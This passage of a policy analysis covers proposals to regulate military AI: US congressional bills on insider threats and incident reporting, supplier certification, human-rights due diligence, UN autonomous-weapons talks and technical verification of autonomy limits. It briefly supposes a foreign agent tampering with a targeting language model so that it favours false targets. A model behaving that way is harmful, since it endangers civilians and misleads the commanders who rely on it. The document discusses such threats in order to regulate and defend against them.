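The lab in the example might discover, after the sale, that its language model often treats old reports as current. It would have to report this if the behaviour posed a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's operations, personnel or systems. The lab's lawyers could plausibly argue that mistakenly bombing a lorry depot endangers none of those things, although a commander would disagree because the strike wasted a missile and left the real launchers intact. The definition does not include harm to civilians, which could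 be added in a few words.

The bill sets no fines or other penalties for the Pentagon or its suppliers. A supplier that hid an incident would breach its contract and might lose the work, but the Pentagon may be reluctant to drop a supplier whose model it needs. Civilian proposals can be much harsher. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft House bill covering the largest AI developers, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

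Other Democrats have proposed more limited bills. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* reports that it would also require detailed records of how the military chose its targets, and protect whistleblowers. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban three uses of AI, including the launch of nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that humans must keep control of some decisions "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", which implies that better test results would never justify handing those decisions to AI.

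### Which defence-technology firms S. 5601 would reach

Banks and Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would apply only to companies that meet two tests.

- **Contract test.** The company has, or seeks, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them.
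- **Research test.** The company and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or the company uses a model from another company that did.

Few defence-technology firms spend as much on AI as a frontier lab, but many build on a lab's model, so the last part of the research test would cover them. The table gives estimated results for six firms, based on public information about their business.

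| Firm | Contract test | Research test | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Met through xAI's agreement worth up to $200 million | Met through xAI's own spending | Almost certainly |
| Palantir | Met through Maven | Met, because its platform offers the labs' models | Almost certainly |
| Anduril | Met if the Army's new network contract counts as AI work | Met if it uses OpenAI's software against drones | Probably |
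| L3Harris | Depends on how much of its work counts as AI | Met if its open models come from a large enough developer | Possibly |
| Shield AI | Depends on the size of its AI contracts | Uncertain if it relies only on its own narrow models | Uncertain |
| Helsing | No known Pentagon contracts of this size | Probably not decisive | Probably not |

Whether a firm like Anduril meets the contract test could depend on how the Pentagon counts a contract's value. Anduril's first agreement for the Army's battlefield network, at $99.6 million, would have fallen just short by itself. The contract it won in October is worth up to $1.8 billion, but if the Pentagon counted only money it had committed to AI work, a firm with a contract that large might stay below the threshold for years.

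The meaning of "uses" could matter even more. If it includes writing code with a model's help, almost every large AI contractor would meet the research test. If it covers only models that are part of the product, a firm that sells only its own vision software could fall outside the test. The narrower reading makes more sense for a bill about model theft, though a spy could also learn a lot from the questions a weapons maker's engineers ask a chatbot.

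S. 5601 would apply further down the supply chain than California's SB 53 does. It would cover a firm that adapts an open model if the original developer had spent enough.

### Security reports and the lorry depot

Companies covered by S. 5601 would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and protect models from theft and tampering. They would send this information with each bid and confirm it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report espionage, sabotage and similar incidents, within 72 hours if the danger to national security was acute. The Pentagon would then have seven days to inform Congress.

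These reports could prevent the strike on the depot if a foreign agent had tampered with the language model to make it favour false targets, but not if everyone was honest and the strike relied on an old report. The bill covers attacks on suppliers but not defects in their products.

That narrow purpose helps explain why both parties support it. In October, Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that insider threats at AI companies were "becoming a direct risk to military operations". IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he cited a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage to benefit businesses in China. In the letter, he identified no new case at the companies that supply the Pentagon. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks also worked on similar reporting rules for the defence act,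 which may give them another way to become law.

The Pentagon would depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. A company could describe excellent access controls in its bid and apply them badly, and the 90-day confirmation would only repeat the description. A better check would be occasional inspections in which officials try to open a model they should not have access to, since the Army found the faults in Anduril's prototype by examining it.

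A House proposal would cover more firms but require less of them. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Ronny Jackson, has no financial threshold, so it would include even a small start-up that runs AI for the Pentagon and has access to models. The Pentagon would advise these firms on insider threats, but they could ignore the advice. This may be reasonable for a company with twenty employees, but it is too weak for any supplier of targeting software, whatever its size.

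### Certification before a sale

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has made the proposal that would most change what suppliers build. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that AI systems should meet standards on robustness, human oversight and other matters before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document would list the tests, representative training data, suitable uses and "known failure modes". ARI reasons that brittleness and opacity are design faults, which an operator can do little about once the system is in the field.

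The defence-technology firm would have to state in writing that its target-ranking program sometimes relies on outdated reports. The Army could then refuse to buy the program, ask for a fix or limit its use. The firm would have a strong reason to fix the fault first, since a rival might report fewer faults. It would also have a reason not to look too hard for faults, so the Army would need to run some of the tests itself.

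ARI also wrote to the two armed services committees in June. Its letter, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), calls for a human to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is the only proposal here that directly addresses the officer's four minutes. A fixed minimum review time would be hard to justify for incoming missiles, but a program could easily require a longer review for a fixed site such as a depot than for a launcher about to fire.

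In October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, joined the call for Congress to act through this year's defence authorisation act. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), Allison McManus argues that the act should include "robust guardrails" to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations as it develops military AI. The act is a sensible choice because it is the one military bill that Congress almost always passes.

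Just Security also argues that most of the public debate concerns autonomous weapons, which are only one kind of military AI that may affect civilians. A bill covering only those weapons would leave out most of the targeting software already in use.

### Objections from the Pentagon and industry

The Pentagon's main objection is that limits could deprive it of a capability in the middle of a war. In a Reuters report relayed by the Baltimore radio station WCBM (2026), a senior defence official warned that overly strict limits on AI contracts could "threaten military missions". He argued that the Pentagon needs flexible access to AI to keep up with China, Russia and the rapid changes in drone warfare.

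This is a serious objection to parts of Gillibrand's bill. If an enemy began jamming the radio links between drones and their operators, the Pentagon might urgently need drones that could finish an attack alone, and Congress can be slow even with a fast-track procedure. A short emergency waiver, with notice to Congress, would address this better than abandoning the ban. The objection is much weaker against requirements for logs, incident reports and tests of target recommendations, because none of these stops a commander from using a program that works.

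The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026) says the House's reporting programme could slow AI adoption. Suppliers might also hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon if they had to report every weakness in them.

That could happen, and testers would lose the extra time that early access gives them. Aviation offers a possible remedy. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system and get limited protection from punishment, and these reports have helped make flying safer. S. 4656 already requires procedures to protect secrets in suppliers' reports. Congress could add that a prompt report about an unfinished model would not count against the company in a later bid, while keeping penalties for companies that conceal a fault in a system already in use.

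### Human-rights due diligence by suppliers

Suppliers can follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights without waiting for Congress to act. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, and they apply to companies of every size and industry, including arms makers. Under them, a company should carry out due diligence, which means finding out how its business might harm people, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and telling others what it did. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should also help to put it right.

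The principles apply even when a customer does the harm. A company that contributes to an abuse should stop contributing. If its product is only linked to the abuse through a customer, it should use whatever influence it has and, if this fails, consider ending the relationship. Companies that cannot deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe, which would include mistaken air strikes. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

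Before selling the target-ranking program, the firm would ask who could die if the program was wrong. It might learn from soldiers that old reports are common, add dates to the list and make the Army's right to updates depend on sharing error figures. It could also plan what to do if an army kept striking civilian sites. Due diligence should begin before the sale, but Microsoft used its influence over Unit 8200 only after journalists had exposed the surveillance.

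The approach improves on the bills in Congress by covering Helsing's sales in Europe as well as Anduril's in the United States, and by starting with the people at risk rather than the Pentagon's interests. But the principles themselves carry no penalty. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has similar standards for multinationals, and people who think a company has ignored them can complain to offices that countries maintain, called national contact points. These offices can mediate and publish findings, but they cannot order a company to stop selling a weapon.

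A European Union directive requires some very large companies to carry out due diligence, but mainly on their own operations and suppliers. It does not cover what customers do with a product, which is where a weapons maker's greatest risks lie. Extending the directive to customers' use of products would be the most direct way to give the UN principles legal force over firms such as Helsing, though governments that have just begun to rearm may not welcome it.

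Checking compliance would be difficult but feasible. A firm could publish its general procedure and the number of sales it had refused or changed, and let an auditor with a security clearance examine individual cases. The auditor would also need to speak to people outside the firm and its customer. An auditor who heard only from the army, for example, would probably miss lorry drivers' accounts of what happened at a depot.

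### The November 2026 weapons convention conference

International rules would bind states, which would then have to control their own armies and firms. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

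Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not decided whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

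The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road", according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

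Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts now have a mandate to draft a text and a deadline. But the countries that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028. The Red Cross noted that 163 states had recently backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. States are more willing to support "an instrument" than a binding one, and the result depends more on the countries that build the most advanced weapons than on the number of states in favour.

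InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials therefore think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, but both treaties made the weapons harder to defend in public. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and they might reject a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

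The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. These rules would apply to Anduril, Helsing and their competitors through national law, even if they trained every model themselves. A drone that hunts for rocket launchers might remain legal, with limits on where and how long it could search. A program that ranks targets would probably fall outside the rules if an officer approved each strike.

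### The summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) covers a wider range of uses, including decision support. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and the United States and China backed the summit's call for responsible use. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final set of principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

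The principles are not binding, and no outside body checks whether countries follow them. They could still be useful if governments turned them into purchasing rules. An army that has promised to test AI before using it could require error figures from every supplier, and countries that buy the same product could share their results. Ten customers asking for the same test might get Palantir to change its software, which a small country could not easily do alone.

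Members could make limited checks on one another through annual reports. Each would report whether it had rules for target recommendations, how it tested them and whether it had investigated any mistaken strikes, without having to name the weapons. This would at least embarrass a country that had endorsed the principles but had no tests to report.

### Verifying limits on autonomy

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on missiles, because autonomy depends mostly on software. Inspectors can count missile launchers on the ground or in satellite photographs, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not. A technician could also change the setting after an inspection. The weapons convention currently has no inspectors.

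This is a strong reason for AI researchers to help design arms control, rather than leave it to diplomats and lawyers. Scientists have done similar work before. An international group of seismologists began studying in 1976 how a network of stations could detect underground nuclear explosions. Much of the technical work was done by the time governments were ready to agree on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries signed in 1996.

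AI researchers could develop tamper-resistant logs for weapons that record when an operator approved a target and what the operator saw. They could also help inspectors compare digital fingerprints of the software a country tested and the software on a deployed drone, which would show whether the two match without revealing the code. Researchers could design trials in which inspectors present a weapon with decoys, civilians and lost radio links, and check whether it stops when it should.

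None of these measures would prevent determined cheating. A country could show inspectors one set of drones and send another to war, or refuse to hand over its records after a suspicious strike. Even harmless updates change a fingerprint, so inspectors would constantly have to ask why it had changed. Verification may therefore work best after an attack, when investigators can compare a weapon's records with the wreckage, radio signals and witnesses' accounts.

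The researchers who know most about these systems often work for companies that sell to armed forces, and few other researchers have access to classified weapons. Governments could fund an independent technical group with members from several countries. It could start by testing the fingerprints and protected records on unclassified drones, before the experts in Geneva finish their work in 2028.
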